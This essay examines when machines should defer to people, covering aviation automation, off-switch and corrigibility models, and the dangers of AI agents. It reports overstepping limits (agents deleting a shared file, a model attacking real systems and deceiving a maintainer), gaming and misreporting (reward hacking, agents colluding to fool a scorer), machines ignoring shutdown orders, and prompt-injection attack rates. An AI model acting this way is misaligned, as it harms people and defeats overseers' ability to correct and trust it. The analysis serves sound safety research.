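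Rare activation gives a faulty system fewer chances to do harm and keeps pilots and drivers from switching off a useful one. MCAS was also meant to act rarely, but its designers overlooked how often it might act within one flight once a sensor had stuck at a wrong value. With a limit on repetition, the Lion Air captain would have had to correct one unwanted movement instead of more than 20.

What happened in these cases depended partly on what the crews knew. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted Auto GCAS partly because they had seen it work and because two arrows on their display came together as a takeover approached. MCAS gave its crews no such sign. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses Dekker and Woods's description of such automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Designers can't guarantee that a machine will never be wrong, so Barshi asks them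 to at least make sure it isn't silent. At Überlingen, the machine gave the crew a correct instruction, but no clear rule told them to obey it.

An easy way to cancel a machine's intervention does little harm in some systems but defeats the purpose of others. An override takes almost nothing away from the F-16's protection, because an unconscious pilot won't press it and a conscious pilot can use it to stop a false activation. On a flight like Germanwings 9525, where the pilot himself was the danger, the same override would have made the protection useless. That aircraft did have Airbus limits that he could not override with the stick, but they did not help because a steady descent into a mountain doesn't exceed any of them.

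## When should a machine defer to a person?

The engineers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system could decide in advance when it should take over from the pilot, because it has one job and they could ask test pilots how late it should act. A household robot or an AI agent will face many choices that nobody has settled in advance, so it needs a general rule for when to defer, meaning when to leave a decision to a person instead of acting on its own estimate. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers such a rule.

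### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered why a machine with a fixed goal might resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so a capable robot would have a reason to disable its switch even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself. They asked what would change if the robot's goal were to benefit a person and it was unsure what would benefit her.

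In their game, the robot considers a single action. *U* is the value of that action to the person, positive if it helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each value *U* might take. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once. This is worth E[*U*], the expected value of *U*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.
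- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A perfect judge allows the action when *U* is positive and refuses it when *U* is negative. The result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger, written max(*U*, 0). Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without her, the robot can do no better than the larger of E[*U*] and 0. The central result is that

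E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of *U* and 0. If the robot gives some probability to the action being helpful and some to its being harmful, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is helpful.

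Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The person's choice is useful to the robot because it depends on *U*. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would carry no information about *U*, so waiting for it could never be better than both acting and stopping.

### Human error and delay

Suppose a household robot proposes to throw out a pile of old papers. With probability 0.8 they are rubbish and *U* is +1. With probability 0.2 the owner needs them and *U* is −3. Acting at once is worth

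0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2

If the owner never errs, deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, because she keeps the papers she needs.

Now let *e* be the probability that she gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. She lets the robot throw out rubbish with probability 1 − *e*, and needed papers with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 1 + 0.2 × *e* × (−3) = 0.8 − 1.4*e*

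This is more than 0.2 as long as *e* is below about 43%. A robot that always threw papers out would be right 80% of the time. The owner can be much less accurate than that and still be worth asking, because her refusals prevent large losses and her mistakes about rubbish do little harm.

Asking also takes time. Let *c* be the cost of the delay and of the owner's attention. Perhaps she is in a meeting, and the lorry that collects the rubbish is already in the street. Deferring is now worth 0.8 − 1.4*e* − *c*, and the highest error rate at which it still beats acting falls quickly as *c* rises:

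| Cost of asking (*c*) | Deferring beats acting if the person errs in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% of cases |
| 0.3 | 21% of cases |
| 0.5 | 7% of cases |
| 0.6 or more | Never, even if she makes no errors |

The same calculation works for any action that is worth taking on average. Let *G* be E[max(*U*, 0)], the gain from the cases in which the action helps, and let *L* be E[max(−*U*, 0)], the loss from those in which it harms. Here *G* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.6. Deferring beats acting when

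*e* < (*L* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a person errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes her more useful than her overall error rate suggests. Automation bias can make her err when much is at stake. Suppose the owner approves all the rubbish but refuses only 13.6% of the harmful requests, the rate at which Claude Code's testers refused planted commands. Deferring to her is then worth about 0.28 before subtracting the cost of asking, barely more than acting without her. If she approves everything, deferring is worth the same as acting without her, minus the cost of asking.

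In an emergency that lasts seconds, both *e* and *c* are high, because a person with one second to decide makes more mistakes and the delay can use up the time in which the action would have worked. If the answer always comes too late, deferring is no better than doing nothing, however good the person's judgement. This is the argument for recovery systems in aircraft, and it is strongest when the pilot is unconscious and can't answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The right action for the car is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

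A lack of time doesn't justify every fast action, though. If the possible harm in the example were −10 instead of −3, acting would be worth −1.2 on average, and a robot with no time to ask should leave the papers alone. To justify taking over, the machine must also have reliable information, and acting must be better on average than doing nothing, given that information.

Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels of automation, later used probability theory to defend machine-initiated takeovers. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that people must have final authority over automation in some contexts but not all.

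A machine may also be able to reduce the loss from asking. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) have the machine plan a sequence of steps, in which it can pass the decision to a person, take it back, or change its arrangements with others to gain time. They criticise the alternative, a single, final choice between acting and handing over. They used the method in a system that helped a research group with its daily work. A scheduling program, for example, might ask whether its user will attend a meeting, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, and then decide for itself. If postponing adds a loss of 0.1 but reduces the loss from delay from 0.5 to 0.1, the total loss is 0.2, and the tolerable error rate in the example rises from 7% to 29%.

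### When disobedience helps

The person in the off-switch game answers one question. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. They don't think a robot should always obey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

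Their robot doesn't know the person's preferences at first and infers them from her orders, some of which are mistakes. Suppose a robot taxi assumes that the value of a route to its passenger is

*θ*₁ × (minutes saved) + *θ*₂ × (money saved)

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are weights for how much she cares about each. One order reveals little about the weights, but after a hundred orders her occasional slips matter less, and the taxi can estimate the weights well. If she then orders a route that makes no sense given those weights, she has probably made a mistake, and the taxi can serve her better by taking another route.

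Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct, the best policy of this kind does at least as well on average as obeying every order, and does better if the person sometimes errs. They call the extra value the autonomy advantage. The robot can gain it only by sometimes disobeying. When the person errs more often, the robot eventually gains more but takes longer to learn what she wants.

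A wrong model can reverse the result. Suppose the passenger gets carsick on the motorway and orders a back road that is slower and costs more. If the taxi's model includes only time and money, and assumes she wants to save both, no weighting of the two can explain her order. The taxi treats it as a mistake and stays on the motorway. In simulations, robots whose models left out things people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than necessary, but eventually did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many factors rather than too few.

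Milli and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a robot's model is missing factors that matter to the person. The robot begins by obeying every order, say the first ten, and checks whether some set of preferences could make each order sensible on its own. If many of the orders seem senseless, the fault is more likely in the model than in the person, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this rule improved the results of robots with missing factors and did not hurt the others in the long run. The simulated people made random errors according to a formula, and real mistakes are less regular. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

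### An overconfident machine defers too little

The main objection to these results is that the machine estimates *U* and *e* itself. Suppose that in the example with the papers the true probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the robot puts the chance of harm at only 0.01. By its own calculation, acting is worth 0.96, and it should defer only to someone who errs in fewer than 3% of cases. If the owner errs in 10% of cases, the robot won't ask her. Under the true probabilities, asking is worth 0.66 and acting is worth 0.2, so she loses 0.46 on average each time the robot acts without asking. A robot with the right probabilities for *U* makes the same mistake if it overestimates how often she errs.

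Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can make a machine ignore an order to shut down. The machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates +54 instead of −50. The faulty machine then prefers the gamble whatever the person wants. It can still infer something about her preferences from an order to shut down, but nothing that would change its choice, so it carries on. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the gamble is worth −50. This produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the other outcomes can make up for.

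The person can be better off again if the machine is built to shut down whenever she orders it to, without consulting its own estimates. She orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it does anything else. But this fails if the machine can find a course of action in which the shutdown button doesn't work. Carey would prefer safety to depend on one small component that engineers have checked, instead of on everything the machine assumes about human values. Hobbs and Li describe run time assurance, which uses the same idea by having a simple system check the commands of a complex one.

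The objection holds even without a programming error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The assistant assigns equal probability to every value of the booking between −10 and +90, which gives a 90% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to her would have an expected value of 40.5 if her answers were never misleading. Because the gain is so small, deferring is worse than booking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. An answer can mislead because the assistant misheard it, or because the user was lying or didn't know her own mind. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which the assistant stops deferring.

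One reply is that a machine should ignore a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this where the machine's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human values correctly, since the machine's uncertainty would lead it to defer. If deferral depends on giving the machine the right probabilities for those values, designers face a problem that is presumably just as hard.

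A machine can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty makes it more likely to defer but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it must choose between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a machine too certain to let people switch it off and one that asks too often to be efficient.

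*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what happens when the game lasts for many rounds. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the wider framework, in which a machine learns what a person wants by working with her. Suppose a machine proposes a harmful action in the first of 100 rounds and the person tells it to shut down. The machine would calculate that it does better to stay on, drop that action and look for a useful one in the other 99 rounds. The post proposes letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so that an order to shut down means no other action is worth trying.

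Learning can also remove the reason to defer, since a machine that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left. That is harmless if it has learned the right thing. In a comment on the post, a researcher who advised on it imagines a machine convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, the machine may conclude that she can't admit what she really likes. The researcher still defends machines that ask only when they are unsure, provided their uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning they are right about 90% of the time when they are 90% confident. An assistant that asks permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless.

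All of these models describe machines that calculate expected values. Neth points out that current AI systems, such as transformer-based language models, are not obviously designed to do this. The formulas are therefore more useful to designers for deciding when a system should ask a person than for predicting what a language model will do.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a machine may do best if it sometimes does not defer, even when the person reasons perfectly and asking carries no penalty.

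In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. An assistant obtains a piece of code that works on just one version, and only the assistant can tell which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
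| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees if she has version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average over both versions is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, which risks only a small loss, and asks only about the newer code.

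Ideally, either the assistant or the person can tell the other everything they have observed. The assistant then loses nothing by always deferring to a fully informed person, or by always deciding when it is the one fully informed. Partial improvements in communication have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person which version she has makes the best assistant ask her less often, because the pair can then coordinate in a new way. Giving people better information can therefore improve the results while reducing the number of decisions they make.

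Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds the costs of asking and overseeing. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a broken bracket. Going ahead would be worth −840 on average, while the same move on a sound shelf would be worth +430. The operator on the floor can't see the bracket. From experience she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the move at

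0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49

She would approve it if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot can predict that asking would change nothing, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. Both act sensibly on their own estimates and with good will.

The operator mistakenly judges the proposal as if the robot's request carried no information. If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know from the request to stop the robot, and giving up 100 to ask would avoid a loss of 840. Tong shows that an operator can learn this over repeated rounds, either from accidents or from the pattern of the robot's requests.

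## What new dangers does a larger role for machines bring?

The warehouse robot had correct information and shared its operator's goal, and the stack still fell. Other machines can lack both advantages, because some pursue a goal that nobody wanted and others are wrong without signaling any uncertainty. A machine can also do harm by talking people into a bad decision, failing in thousands of teams at once, acting faster than anyone can follow, or obeying an intruder. Firm limits on what a machine can do protect people from most of these dangers better than a reviewer who approves its actions. The main exception is persuasion, because a machine can persuade people without any authority to act.

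### Pursuing the wrong goal

Developers often train AI agents by rewarding results that pass an automatic check. The check stands in for what people want, so an agent can learn to pass it without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

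A much more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

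Having a human in the loop therefore worked, but conditions were favourable, because the maintainer had the power to refuse and did not depend on the agent for information about the project. The people on the loop did less well. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI described the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance.

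Reading a model's stated reasons may not help a supervisor much. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model's stated reasoning often included invalid arguments that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question from the researchers was that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

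Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These are some of its results, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
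| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. If real tasks resembled the test, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of them would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also doubts that the best-scoring model is well behaved. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user intended.

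Serious cases may be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, many from testing and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. However, an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and Anthropic was examining its own product. Reports from ordinary users suggest that lesser problems are common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports, none verified, of which an automatic classifier rated 121 as severe. The most frequent complaint was overeagerness, in 43% of reports, while only 6% concerned reward hacking. Nobody knows how many sessions passed without problems, so the reports can't show how often problems occur.

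Another reply is that people can catch this behaviour if they look. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. The agent did not manage to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Limiting what an agent may do also helps, provided that something other than the agent enforces the limits. Kouremetis (2026) tested written instructions on 22 models doing cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. The strictest wording cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the instructions made cheating more common in four models. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang put a fixed rule between five models and their tools, then told the models to cheat. The rule cut successful cheating by about 79%. Dang works for a security company, and the two tests are too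 different to compare directly. But the rule worked on agents that were trying to cheat, and an instruction can't be expected to do that. AISI has drawn a similar conclusion. A model with no outside connection could not have reached the maintainer, and AISI staff must now justify internet access each time they grant it.

### Guessing without saying so

A machine with the right goal can still be wrong, but a team can cope with that if the machine signals when it is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often guess instead. Most tests give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. If tests deducted three marks for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average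 score only when the model was more than 75% confident.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, around the time of Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

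These rates are not the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right and guesses on a share *h* of the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

(1 − *a*)*h* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*]

Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first, with *h* at 59%, leaves 16% of the questions unanswered, and about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. With *h* at 4%, the second gives wrong answers less than 3% of the time when it answers, but it leaves 38% of the questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on the user. A novelist may prefer the one that guesses more, while a pharmacist checking a dose needs the one that is less often wrong, even if it answers fewer questions.

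The figures also show that a knowledgeable model doesn't necessarily admit what it doesn't know. Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models and cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, yet it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. A buyer who picks the most knowledgeable model may get one whose errors are harder to recognise.

A person in the loop reduces this danger mainly when an answer is easy to check. A lawyer, for example, can look up a case that a model cites and find that it doesn't exist. A narrower grant of authority would let the machine act only on answers that a second source confirms, and hand the rest to a person. The F-16's ground-avoidance system follows the same principle by switching itself off when its data conflict. The drawback, which Bainbridge would have recognised, is that people then receive only the hardest cases and get little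 practice on easy ones.

### Swaying the people who decide

An AI adviser with no formal power can still settle a decision if it is persuasive enough. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) reported a more reassuring result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

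The two studies are compatible if persuasion depends on attention. A full set of arguments persuades people far more than a remark slipped into a conversation about something else. Work in a team is closer to the first situation, because the machine gives its arguments about a choice when somebody has to make it, often before they have a firm view. The specialists in causal inference who mostly followed Claude Code's randomly assigned preference were in that position.

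A machine's ability to persuade people can be useful. The program that reminded a physician about her patient's diabetes helped because it could change her mind, and a machine's objection to a mistake does no good if nobody ever listens. The danger is that a machine can also persuade people when it is wrong, since a model that guesses fluently can defend the guess just as fluently.

Influence can also run the other way. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An assistant that agrees with every plan won't protect a surgeon who is about to make a mistake. Gray Swan reports a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The model also scored 30.7% on a test for "dark patterns", which are manipulative tactics.

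Adding a human approver does little here, because the approver is the person the machine persuades. Taking away the machine's power to act doesn't help either, because it can persuade people through advice alone. Narrowing the advice might help. A program could lay out the evidence for each option without recommending one, or answer only the questions people ask. An organisation can also ask a colleague who hasn't talked to the machine to review the decision. The software maintainer in the AISI case was in a similar position, as an outsider with no stake in the agent's success.

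### One model in many teams

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a diagnostic program that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one hospital a year will have a failure, whether they all use the same program or 100 unrelated ones. If the programs are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the hospitals share one program and its faults appear everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail together. A hospital in trouble can normally send patients to a neighbour, but it can't do so if every other hospital is in trouble too.

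Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The software had deep access to each computer, and every customer received the faulty update at nearly the same time.

Buying from several AI companies gives less protection against errors than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared models on a public leaderboard and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

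Agents that work together can also pass bad behaviour to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

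Because the experiments changed one thing at a time, they are good evidence that exposure causes the cheating, but weaker evidence of how far it would spread in a company where agents do varied work and people check some of it. At least one large case has occurred outside such experiments. According to Faisal, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

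Human reviewers protect against shared failure only if they still judge independently of the model and can work without it. Reviewers should also be able to remove a cheat from the shared record, because Vaid's results suggest that catching it is not enough if other agents can still read it.

Narrower authority works better against this danger when it limits how far a single fault can spread. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages. If a company first sends a faulty update to 1% of 8.5 million computers, 85,000 crash, and the company has time to withdraw the update before it reaches the rest. A hospital network could also introduce a new diagnostic model in stages, keeping some hospitals on the old method for comparison.

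### Escalation at machine speed

Two machines that respond to each other form a loop that may have no person in it. If they make one move a second between them, and each move is 10% stronger than the last, then after a minute the moves are about 300 times as strong as at the start (1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304). If each move is 10% weaker than the last, the exchange dies away. At one move an hour, the same growth would take two and a half days, which would give people time to intervene.

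*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two regulators, describes how automated trading contributed to a fall in the US stock market that day. An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the high trading volume by selling faster, although few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. It finished in 20 minutes. The firm's previous sale of that size, which combined trading by people with programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

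The fall ended when the exchange's computers, without human intervention, detected the danger and paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. The causes of the fall remain in dispute, partly because a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

People can also be too slow to stop a machine even when they are present throughout. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders when the market opened. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million.

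The evidence about war comes from games. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, ran a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing.

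Payne's models played a written game with no lives at stake, and newer models have since replaced them. His result also needs a human comparison, which *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) provides for a different crisis. In that study, 214 national security experts played through a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The experts and the simulated players broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected them. These findings are a reason not to let a model choose military actions on its own, but they are weaker evidence about a model that advises a cautious commander.

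It is unclear whether that commander could stay cautious. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer, points out that armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than the enemy. The faster they decide, the less time commanders have to understand the machine's reasoning, and inexperienced commanders may defer to it more. Human approval can therefore slow a crisis that unfolds over hours, if leaders accept the delay, but not one that unfolds over seconds.

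During those seconds, it helps to give machines more authority to stop than to act. An exchange loses little by pausing trading unnecessarily for five seconds. Trading firms can also cap how much a program may sell in a minute and set a price below which it must stop. The selling program of 2010 had no such price limit. Missile defence is harder because waiting can be fatal. A commander could still let a system shoot down incoming missiles automatically but leave people to decide on any strike against the launch site. An error by one side's computer would then waste an interceptor rather than start attacks between the two sides.

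### Takeovers that misfire or serve an intruder

A machine that can take control from a person may do so even when nothing is wrong with the person. Faulty sensors caused this on the 737 MAX, but people can also feed false data to working sensors. Since 2023, transmitters in and around war zones have sent out fake satellite-navigation signals that make aircraft miscalculate their position. In a 2024 report, OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that these signals affected about 1,500 flights a day by that August, up from about 300 in January. As a result, some crews received terrain warnings to pull up while cruising far above any mountain.

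These crews could ignore the system because it only gives spoken warnings. The system that Lawless and colleagues propose for flights like Germanwings 9525 would pull the aircraft up by itself and would not return control to the crew. If it relied on satellite navigation, someone on the ground could transmit false signals that make a healthy crew's aircraft climb into the path of another. An override would protect the crew but defeat the system's purpose. A narrower design could require a second kind of measurement that the intruder can't easily falsify, such as height above the ground measured directly by radar, and limit how long the machine may hold control.

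An intruder can also take over the machine itself and gain whatever authority its designers gave it. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely cut the drive to the wheels of a Jeep on a motorway. The driver, a journalist who had agreed to the test, could not restore the power. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A limit that exists only in software protects people only while an intruder can't change the software. At first some limits on the car's computer still held, and the researchers could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. A year later, with a computer plugged into the car, they could steer it at speed.

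AI agents can be hijacked more simply, because they take instructions in ordinary language and can mistake text in a web page or an email for an order from their user. Gray Swan (2025) paid volunteers to make 22 models misbehave, and about 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. In the company's November 2026 contest, which used other models and tasks, 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall, and 0.3% did against the most resistant model. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, 1,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success against even that model.

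Asking a person to approve each action offers limited protection, as the test with planted commands in Claude Code showed. Restricting the agent's powers helps even when nobody notices a planted command. An agent that reads email from strangers but has no access to the company's bank account can't pay an intruder, however persuasive the intruder's message is.

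## What do laws and military rules require, and who is responsible?

Lawmakers have mostly relied on people to catch machines' mistakes, although experiments show that people often miss them. Newer rules call for an overseer who is not only present but also understands the system and has the authority to overrule it. Other laws, mainly in transport, require machines that step in when people fail. After an accident, courts and regulators have to divide responsibility among the person, the organisation that used the machine and the company that built it.

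### The overseer in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, assess credit or guide the police. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
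- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system with a button or similar means that leaves it in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Both people look at the same pair of faces, so they are likely to make some of the same errors, which the second check won't catch.

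The organisation that uses a system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody has explained exactly how to meet or enforce this requirement.

A deeper weakness of Article 14 is that it lists abilities overseers must be given rather than results they must achieve. The testers in the planted-command experiment with Claude Code had most of these abilities but still approved most of the dangerous commands. The word "effectively" may let regulators ask how many errors an overseer catches, but the Act sets no figure.

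An amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

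Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with no person taking part, if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

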